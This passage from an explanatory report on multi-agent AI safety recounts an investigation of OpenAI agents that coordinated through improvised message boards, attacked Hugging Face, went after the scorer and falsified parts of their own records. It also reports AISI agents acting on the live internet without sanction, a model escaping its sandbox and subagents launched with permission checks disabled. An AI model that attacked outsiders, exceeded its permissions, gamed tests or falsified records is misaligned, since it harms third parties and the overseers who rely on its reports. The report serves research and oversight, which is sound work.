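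Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The coordinator had wide influence but not control, since other agents sent nine-tenths of the assignments even while it was active. Other agents also led the attack on Hugging Face, directing participants into specialised "lanes". The coordinator sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test's own, and it seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when they found none.

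In Anthropic's game-building swarms, naming one agent the CEO made little difference. Here the coordinator took on the role itself, and its projects seemed likely to help every agent with an impossible task. That may be why so many agents accepted its assignments, although nobody has tested this.

Agents also invented rules for sharing things. They used a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and a VETO to object to a plan, and only the "owner" of a shared item was allowed to change it. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate with a copy hesitated to break the ownership rule, looked at how agents had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead.

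The records show how one convention arose. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first. Mailboxes then spread, and at least one agent stated in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. Reading the agents' reasoning made it possible to distinguish the two inventions from the later copying, which could not have been done by counting mailboxes.

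By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Some experiments, though, were possible only in a group. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn what happens next, but it can help other agents find out.

### Agents that risked their own task

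Experiments of this kind could crash an agent or make it fail its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. Some volunteers ended their own runs. One tried a risky action at another agent's urging and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the action.

Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, another asked it to "please honor commit" because the result would help hundreds of others. An agent with a very large budget left was also reluctant, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

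That reasoning suggests these acts were less selfless than they look. Many volunteers had already seen the illegitimate answer to their own task and believed the scorer would fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit.

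Still, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own task, and the investigators noticed no free riding. A commenter on the forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggested that agents helped others hoping for help in return. But explicit trades were rare, and an agent that ends its own run cannot be repaid. The post itself suggests that agents came to see themselves as members of a swarm by reading messages from agents that already did. If so, their language should have become more collective over time, which researchers could check in the transcripts.

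### How the investigators worked

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285, along with the full set of messages. On the second visit they tested how complete this material was. They drew messages at random, picked out 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and could find the sender of only 3. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

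For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple text search for traces of the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and this time identified the likely sender of 99. Few of the board's participants are therefore likely to be missing, although some transcripts have gaps or end early.

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping others without benefit to itself. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote summaries, which the investigators spot-checked. The investigators used text patterns to sort the messages by type,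 such as questions and results, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort them by project.

The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from the company.

### Limits on access and analysis

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI responded. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the investigation covers only part of what they did.

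OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the account paraphrases many others, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

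The data arrived late, and each batch changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. They did not have time to repeat all their earlier analyses on the larger dataset.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a misleading description. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. One researcher jokingly called the process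 a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

The figure of 1,200 agents closely matches the result of a plain text search, so it is more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers and the account of their motives, which depend on the model's judgement. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model may also have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, so the accounts of teamwork need the most caution.

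### Peer influence and correlated failure

Anderson published an interpretation on the same day as the investigation, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave earlier in August. Anderson argued that the group made its members' failures worse. Agents saw others attacking and took that as a reason to continue, and they used methods that others had shared. One can say that contact with the group made each agent worse, or treat the group itself as an agent that behaved worse than its members.

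Anderson's larger concern is correlated failure. Copies of one model are likely to fail in the same situations, so a large group could suddenly start acting harmfully even if no agent had a lasting hidden goal. This danger would remain even if a model showed no consistent harmful goal across different situations, which a company might cite as evidence that the model is safe.

Anderson describes two ways such a turn can happen. A bad idea can pass from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment can affect many agents directly. Both may have happened here. The board's founder passed its mistake about the scorer on to its successor, but agents that read the same paper could also have made that mistake independently.

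Anderson also expects swarms to drift towards ambitious goals, because an agent with larger goals has more reason to recruit others. The incident offers little support for this, as Anderson partly concedes. The agents' methods became more ambitious, but their goal was still to pass a test.

### Whether like-minded agents found one another

The rival explanation is that the board mostly brought together agents that were already inclined to cheat. Anderson raises this possibility too, and OpenAI's figures strongly support it as an account of who reached the board. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% came from the 22% that no model has ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

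(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Only a few per cent of the agents that OpenAI launched joined the board, so its members were far from a random sample.

The agents' tendency to cooperate may also have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with subagents through an official tool, and found that in rare cases they had learned to improvise communication channels when the tool was missing. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that held an earlier board, erasing its messages. Two days later, agents started two new boards within about six hours, and the agent that started the second had no information about the first. OpenAI's report shows that responders had noticed a board on 27 June, although the leaders responsible did not understand its significance. Anderson, however, writes that OpenAI had cleared the earlier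 board without detecting it.

However, selection cannot explain what happened on 11 July, because the 533 agents were already on the board when the attack began to spread quickly. Most of them joined the attack after other agents had posted a method that worked. The investigators had an AI model look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive.

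| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

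Most of these agents therefore had their own reasons to use the method once they had it. But an agent can be influenced by its peers without writing that down, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. At least one agent did mention its peers: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Peers could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Such restraint was rare. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Anderson suggests that this too may result from selection, since agents that were already cheating had less reason to report others.

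Another post, *The Hugging Face cascade*, compares the attack to a revolution in which each person joins once enough others have. In the author's simulation, participation rises from 20% to 90% in about 20 minutes when every agent has the same threshold for joining. The real rise took about ten hours, so the author concludes that the agents differed in how readily they joined.

A simpler model fits the same two figures without any influence from the number of participants. Suppose each agent still outside the attack joins with the same probability every hour, whatever the others do. For the share outside to fall from 80% to 10% in ten hours, that probability must be

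1 − (0.10/0.80)^(1/10) ≈ 0.19,

or 19% an hour. Agents may simply have read the board at different times or finished other work first. The author also acknowledges that there is no evidence that agents could see a running count of participants.

### A similar case in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed unsanctioned cooperation later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left.

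The case shows that cooperation without permission is not limited to OpenAI's models, though Anderson points out that Anthropic may train its models to work with subagents in a similar way to OpenAI. Some agents broke the rules because faulty instructions led them to believe that they could not succeed otherwise, but others did so even when they had what they needed. The cooperation was on a much smaller scale than at OpenAI, and AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

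### An experiment that could separate the explanations

OpenAI could use its existing records to compare agents that reached the board with others on the same task that did not. Tens of thousands of agents worked on 898 tasks, which means more than 20 attempts per task on average. But an agent that searched hard enough to find the board may have been more inclined to cheat from the start.

To remove that problem, a researcher would have to decide by chance which agents see what. The agents would work in a sealed network containing an imitation of an outside company, half on solvable tasks and half on impossible ones. Each would then see one of four boards:

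- a board with neither a method of attack nor any mention of what other agents are doing;
- a board with a working method only;
- a board with posts showing that many peers have joined an attack, but no method;
- a board with both.

Among agents with the same task and method, the posts about peers should raise the share that attacks if peers influence one another, and make no difference if like-minded agents merely found one another. A large effect of the method alone would mean the board mattered mainly because it made the attack possible. Vaid used planted cheats to test a similar question about forbidden shortcuts in code, but not about attacks on outsiders.

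An experiment with eight combinations of task and board would need about 80 agents in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. But scripted boards would show only how one agent reacts. To learn whether an attack grows, the researcher would also have to run many separate groups, let agents post in some and only read in others, and compare whole groups.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted research access to it. The investigators could not query it either. They could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result might not hold for the deactivated model.

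## Who does the research and how it is coordinated

To find out how OpenAI's agents influenced one another, a team would need a randomised design, money for several hundred long runs, and a model that only OpenAI has. Hardly any team has all three. Companies control the newest models, while many of the most careful experiments come from universities, where researchers have to find the money for computing. In June 2026, five organisations launched a joint fund for research on interacting agents.

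### The joint funding call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org announced a funding call for multi-agent AI safety research, offering up to $10 million in total (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, ARIA is a British public research funder, and Google.org is Google's charitable arm.

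The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a funding call run by Schmidt Sciences. Tier 1 grants of up to $300,000 are for pilot studies and other exploratory work, and Tier 2 grants of $300,000 to $1 million are for more ambitious projects. Projects last one to two years. Universities and other nonprofit institutions may lead them, while companies may take part only as partners. Independent researchers can apply if they find a nonprofit to manage the award.

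The $10 million would pay for ten grants of $1 million or 33 grants of $300,000. This is not much money for running large groups of the strongest models. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, so a $300,000 Tier 1 grant would not have covered their computing, let alone salaries.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog by 26 October.

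The call has four priority areas, which Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes in detail:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds.** Researchers would build realistic environments in which populations of advanced agents can interact for long periods, and in which other teams can repeat the experiments.
- **The science of agent networks.** Projects would study how the agents' properties and connections shape what the group does, including whether it gains dangerous abilities that no member has.
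- **Agent infrastructure.** Teams would stress-test the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make binding commitments.
- **Oversight and control.** This covers ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents that caused it, and stabilise a network, for example by limiting how fast agents can act.

Schmidt Sciences particularly emphasizes testbeds because researchers in the other three areas need them to try out their ideas. It also asks for ways around the trade-off between size and realism, such as training small, cheap models to imitate the strongest ones.

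The funders will not support work on "toy systems", such as repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to agents with tools and memory in realistic settings. Many existing experiments on games and pricing would probably fail this test if proposed today. The funders also exclude measures against unequal access to capable agents, the problem that Anthropic's Project Deal pointed to.

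The funders also exclude solutions that depend on one principal controlling all the agents, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face all worked for OpenAI, and those that cooperated without permission in AISI's tests all worked for AISI. The funders want to pay for work that the market would not produce, and a company already has commercial reasons to keep its own agents under control. That is a sensible use of charitable money, but outsiders who want to improve how a company controls its own swarms will have to look elsewhere for funding.

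### What each group contributes

A company can test a model before releasing it, run thousands of copies and read what agents do in the company's daily work. It also decides how much to publish. Anthropic, for example, did not release the code for its August study of swarms.

University researchers mostly have to use models that anyone can buy or download, but they have more freedom to publish and often more reason to show their methods. Vaid, for instance, preregistered experiments, and Hou and Ji released their code. Some university researchers study questions with no obvious commercial value. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave €172,000 to a University of Bonn project on when learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to. The foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a comparison of four mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile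 even for selfish agents.

Evaluation organisations negotiate for access that universities rarely get. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, outside evaluators may receive versions of a model with or without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity and published it.

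Such disclosures can change a company's own conclusions. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Funders influence which questions researchers ask. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains in *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* that it considers failures between agents with different objectives the most important, so proposals about agents that share a goal are less likely to score highly. Researchers have tended to do the opposite, studying miscoordination far more often than collusion. The foundation's preference could help correct that imbalance.

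The fellowship gives each student $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, plus small equipment grants and introductions to other researchers. This year the foundation is not paying tuition or living costs. It also supports early-career researchers through two outside programmes, the PIBBSS Fellowship and MATS.

The table gives one output for each of several teams.

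| Team | Kind of organisation | One output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | Experiments with swarms that search for flaws, write software and set prices |
| OpenAI | AI company | Technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | *Distributional AGI Safety*, on general intelligence spread across many agents |
| Microsoft | Technology company | Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market for shopping agents |
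| Vaid, Harvard Business School | University | Randomised experiments on how cheating spreads |
| METR and Redwood Research | Nonprofit evaluators | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| AISI | Government evaluator | Incident report on agents that acted on the live internet |
| Andon Labs | Startup | Vending-Bench Arena, a competition between agents that run vending machines |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Funder and research group | A taxonomy of multi-agent risks |

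Many organisations do more than one of these jobs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and also funds research. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, it announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting critical infrastructure and social systems from AI risks, a much broader subject than agent interaction. Company researchers also work with universities. Microsoft Research's *Quantifying and Mitigating Emerging Risks in Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes a project with people from Stanford, Georgia Tech and Tsinghua to build a simulation for studying collusion and leaks of private information.

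### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA contributes to the joint call but also has a much larger programme of its own, *Scaling Trust*, whose budget it gives as nearly £50 million. The programme aims to let agents that belong to different people make and keep agreements securely. One track funds open-source tools, another funds fundamental theory, and a third funds the Arena, where teams will test the tools in competition.

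ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) describes plans to fund four to six teams on a tooling track, and three research centres and four to twelve other teams on a theory track. Grants were to range from £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, but the theory track is starting with only two teams. ARIA is still accepting proposals for both tracks and awards grants every quarter, so the balance may change.

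One of the tooling teams, led by Prorok at the University of Cambridge, is embedding watermarks in robots' movements to certify the programs that control them. ARIA is funding theoretical work on models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. If this succeeds, an agent could verify a stranger's answer without trusting the stranger.

The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. The prize pool will be several million pounds. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) states that anyone in the world will be able to take part.

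The Arena should be more realistic than most existing experiments, because the agents will face opponents with a financial reason to break them. Realism also makes it harder to contain mistakes like Ash's false warning in *Agents of Chaos*, because agents that sell real products need contact with outsiders.

ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, but now expects to open it in early 2027.

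### The Concordia contest

When teams each build their own test, their agents are hard to compare. A contest solves this by running everyone's agents through the same scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored one at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and 25 teams submitted agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. The paper's main authors come from 13 institutions.

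Concordia is software for simulating social situations in text. Each agent describes what it wants to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens and tells the agents what they can observe. The contest had five kinds of situation:

- friends choose a pub, but disagree about which is best and may find it closed;
- fruit merchants haggle over prices;
- workers decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough of them join;
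- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play a series of social dilemmas and can talk between rounds.

Every entry ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team with more money could not win by using a stronger one. Teams submitted only the code around the model, which did things like manage its memory and prepare information for each decision.

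Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with different places, times, partners and numbers of players. This guards against a familiar problem in machine learning, where a system does well on the examples its makers used but poorly on others.

The organisers also varied whether an entry was in the majority. In "resident" scenarios, most players are copies of the entry and a few are background players written by the organisers. In "visitor" scenarios, the entry joins a majority of background players. With five workers, for example, a resident test might put four copies of the entry with one worker who never strikes, to see whether the copies keep cooperating. A visitor test might put one copy among four workers who strike only when others do, to see whether it recognises the pattern and joins in. An agent that always cooperates,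 or never does, should struggle in at least some of these tests, because a few of the groups offered no real opportunity to cooperate.

The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible result in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, but it varied greatly between scenarios and was close to 0.9 in one. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent".

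To rank the entries, the organisers used Elo ratings, which chess players also use. In the usual version, an agent with rating A has an expected score against an agent with rating B of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw. Small differences in Elo can be due to chance, so Smith and colleagues tried several other ranking methods. The same three agents ranked highest each time.

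Before the contest, the organisers labelled each kind of situation with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues estimate that requiring any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few situations. For example, only the pub situation was labelled "coordination", so anything else that made choosing a pub difficult could also explain the low scores there.

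Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones. They may have fitted their code too closely to the public examples, a problem the new scenarios were meant to detect. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text, so some failures had little to do with cooperation. It was a small model even in 2024, and the 0.426 average doesn't show what current models can do. The method is more useful than the score because anyone could run the same kind of test on newer models.

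### Why a ranking can reward spite

The incentives in a contest can also work against what the organisers want to measure. Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026) that if entrants play against the same opponents they are trying to outrank, they can improve their own position by hurting an opponent.

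Suppose two agents each have 1,000 points, and one can give up one point to make the other lose 100. It should refuse if the prize is proportional to points, since it would only lose a point, but accept if the prize goes to the higher-ranked agent, since it would then lead 999 to 900. The incentive to harm a rival is strongest when there are few serious rivals, because damage to a randomly chosen opponent in a large field rarely affects who wins.

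Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. Giving up a point to take 100 from an opponent can then only hurt an agent's rank, because the two are ranked separately. But each agent meets fewer opponents: with 40 entrants, it would meet 20 instead of 39, which makes the random error in its average score about 40% larger (√(39/20) ≈ 1.4). Outsiders could also merge the two rankings, which would restore the incentive to lower opponents' scores.

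Oesterheld's argument concerns tournaments in general, but it applies to the final stage of the Concordia contest. In the first stage, entries met only the organisers' background players, so no team could gain by hurting a rival. The best five or six (the paper gives both numbers) then played against each other for the final ranking, so hurting a rival could have improved a team's rank. The scenarios limited this incentive because they mostly rewarded mutual gains, so an agent that hurt a partner would often hurt itself. There is no evidence that any finalist behaved spitefully.

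The same question will matter more in ARIA's Arena, where the prizes are far larger. If ARIA awards them by rank, sabotaging a competitor could be a winning strategy. That may be acceptable in a test of security, but the results would then be a poor measure of how well agents cooperate.

### Tests of groups in system cards

Contests and academic experiments mostly use models that are already public. Outsiders depend on system cards to learn about tests done before release. At least four of the cards Anthropic published in 2026 include tests in which several agents work together.

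| Model and date | Task | Result for one agent | Result for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Finding obscure information online | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Finding obscure information online | Lower than the group's | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Finding obscure information online | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Rebuilding programs | 60% of hidden checks passed | Same score in under half the time |
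| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Rebuilding programs | 60% of hidden checks passed | Same score in half the time |

The June figure comes from Natural20's newsletter *Mythos 5 Just Got Released*, and the February figures come from Anthropic's corrected system card. Anderson's August list of such tests also includes Vending-Bench Arena but omits at least the February test, so other developers' system cards may also contain tests that Anderson missed.

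These tests measure how much better or faster a group can work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two arrangements. In one, five or ten agents receive the same task and can message each other, and one of them leads. In the other, a lead agent can start any number of subagents and gives each its own instructions.

On the search task, the team of five was 5.6 times as fast as a single agent and the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little more time. The team of five could be more than five times as fast because each member could use at most 1 million tokens, while the single agent could use up to 10 million, one after another. Anthropic acknowledges that teams generally reach a given score faster but at a higher cost.

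None of the results in the table shows whether the agents would collude, sabotage each other or copy a teammate's cheat. A company could add such a test with little extra work because it already has the software for running teams of agents. For example, it could plant an accepted cheat in one agent's code, as Vaid did, and count how many teammates copy it.

Some relevant evidence came from monitoring instead. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found cases in which the model started subagents with their permission checks switched off. These and other attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A test of a single agent that cannot start others would not have revealed this behaviour.

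### Conflicts of interest and lost access

Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents, helps pay for the joint call and considers the applications together with the other funders. Whichever funder pays for a project may also attach further conditions. A company could therefore discourage research that might embarrass it, even without meaning to. Three things offer some protection: companies may not lead projects, four other organisations are involved (although Google.org is hardly independent of Google DeepMind), and Schmidt Sciences typically does not seek ownership of the results. Outsiders could judge the risk better if the funders published who paid for each project and on what conditions.

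Andon Labs has a similar conflict. It is helping to build ARIA's Arena, and AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* describes its main customers as AI labs that want to know how well their models work autonomously. The company therefore has a reason not to upset those labs. So far it has still published unflattering results, including several about Claude models, though outsiders cannot know what it might have left out.

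Researchers can also lose access to the model they are studying, as happened when OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Ordinary product changes can remove the models they use as graders. When Anthropic ran DRACO, a test of long research reports, it had to replace the original grader, Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. Anthropic notes that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 percentage points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same. Multi-agent studies that use a language model to judge collusion or cheating face the same risk. Researchers can avoid it by using models that anyone can download, but those are not the models that companies are about to release.

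Funding can also be withdrawn, because Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects in one-year instalments and doesn't guarantee the later ones. It will pay for several years at once if a university's rules require that for hiring, but other teams may find it hard to commit to long experiments. The call offers money but not access to unreleased models or internal transcripts, so a university that wins a grant will still have to negotiate with companies for that access.

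With so many separate projects, some work is bound to overlap. Microsoft has built a simulated marketplace and is working on another testbed for collusion, Andon Labs runs a simulated business competition, ARIA is building a real one, and the joint call invites proposals for more. If each records agents' actions differently, researchers will struggle to compare results. Schmidt Sciences therefore also welcomes proposals for tools that connect different testbeds or keep logs across many agents.

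Some repetition is useful. Someone who read only Vaid's study of cheating, or only the one by Hu and colleagues, could have formed too simple a view of which company's models copy cheats. A second study is most useful when it changes something on purpose and keeps the rest the same, which is easier if the first team has shared its code.

### Problems between companies

Suppose a traveller's agent runs on one company's model and an airline's agent on another's, and the two settle into a pattern that raises fares. Each company can test its own model, but neither is responsible for the combination. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in teams, for example, it used several copies of that model. Researchers such as Lee have mixed models from different companies, but only after the models were released, when a dangerous combination might already be in use.

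An evaluator with early access to both models could test how they interact before release. AISI could plausibly do this, since it already tests some models before release, including Opus 5. But both companies would have to agree, and each might worry about revealing its model's weaknesses to a competitor.

Governments and standards bodies have not yet settled who should do such work. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* says AI safety institutes are only starting to develop methods for evaluating how agents interact, while companies have strong incentives to deploy quickly. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* proposed five kinds of action: giving agents standard identities, testing how they behave with other systems, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents, and using tools such as liability and insurance to reward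 good conduct. The memo came out of a workshop of 40 experts held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* announced a seminar to discuss who is best placed to carry out each action.

Incident reports show why this research needs cooperation between companies. Only OpenAI had records of what the Hugging Face attackers wrote and reasoned. If agents from two companies had planned the attack together, each company would have had only part of the conversation. Investigators would have needed permission from both companies and a way to match one company's agents to the messages in the other's logs. Standard identities for agents would make this easier, but someone would still need the authority to ask for the logs.

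## How the study designs compare

Researchers usually have to choose between control and realism. They can run a pricing game hundreds of times and change one word of the prompt, but they can't rerun Moltbook's first month. The table compares the main designs, with one example of each. The ratings for control, realism and cost are rough, since few studies report what they spent.

| Design and example | Control | Realism | Independent runs | Cost | Who can do it | Claim it supports |
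|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game: the naming game | High | Low | 40 groups for one pair of letters | Low | Anyone who can pay for model access | An effect exists, and how it arises in that game |
| Simulated market: Chupilkin | High | Low to medium | 10 markets per model and set of rules | Low | Anyone who can pay for model access | How rules, prompts or models change prices and trade |
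| Shared workspace: Anthropic | Medium | Medium | 120 per model with three agents, apparently one with 45 | High for swarms | Companies, or universities with small teams | How well given models coordinate on a given task |
| Randomised experiment: Vaid | High | Medium | Usually 84 agents per condition, but only 12 large networks | Medium | Universities and companies | What causes a behaviour, and how strongly |
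| Live laboratory: Shapira and colleagues | Low | High | 1 | Mostly researchers' time | A laboratory with willing volunteers | A weakness exists |
| Public network: Moltbook | None | High | 1 | Low | Anyone, if the data are public | Patterns in what accounts did, but rarely why |
| Incident investigation: Wijk and colleagues | None | Complete | 1 | High | Outsiders whom the company invites | What happened in one case |

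Studies with larger groups and more realistic settings tend to have fewer runs, which limits what they can show. One run can prove that something happens, but it takes many more to show that it is rare. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases with an accepted cheat, but a model that cheats 3.5% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same.

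### Why a thousand agents may count as a few

If a thousand agents trade in one market and 600 settle on the same price, counting those 600 choices as separate pieces of evidence is an error called pseudoreplication. The choices are linked because the agents could see one another's prices, and a different early offer might have led them all to a different price. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a wireless network, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times.

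Medical and educational researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or classes to a treatment. They correct for it with the design effect, as *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of members in each group, and ρ measures how alike they are. ρ is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group does the same thing. The total number of members divided by the design effect is the number of independent individuals that would give equally precise results.

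If ρ is 0.05, 12 groups of 256 agents, the size of Vaid's networks, have a design effect of 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, so the 3,072 agents count as about 223 independent ones. Larger groups would hardly help, because 12 groups of any size can never count as more than 12/0.05 = 240 agents, but doubling the number of groups would double the 223. The result also depends heavily on ρ, which in studies of people mostly lies between 0 and 0.20. The 3,072 agents count as about 865 if ρ is 0.01 and about 59 if it is 0.20.

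In Vaid's real networks, 780 of the 3,072 places went to planted agents, leaving 2,292 live ones. Vaid counts each live agent once per round, which gives 9,167 observations. Cheating reached 34% in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones but, judging by the sample sizes, only eight networks worked on the one problem where any agent cheated. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect a difference between the two kinds of network. The experiments with planted records are much stronger in this respect because their agents did not read one another's live work.

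*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) estimated ρ for groups of eight copies of a model. The agents spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. The estimates ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At the top of that range, the design effect is 1.91, so eight agents provide about as much information as four independent agents. At the bottom, agents from the same run were slightly less alike than agents from different runs. Each condition had at most eight runs, so the estimates are too imprecise to give a standard value of ρ for other studies.

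The remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as the share of agents that cheated, and compare runs instead of agents. This requires enough runs to detect a difference. Zheng and colleagues used an exact permutation test, which checks how many ways of dividing the runs between two conditions would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Three runs per condition can be divided in 20 ways. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, swapping the two conditions gives an equally large difference, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four runs per condition, there are 70 possible divisions and the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

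The runs must also be independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) points out that conditions which reuse the same starting populations and networks do not count as separate replications. If they agree, the result is consistent within that set-up but may not hold elsewhere.

### Wording

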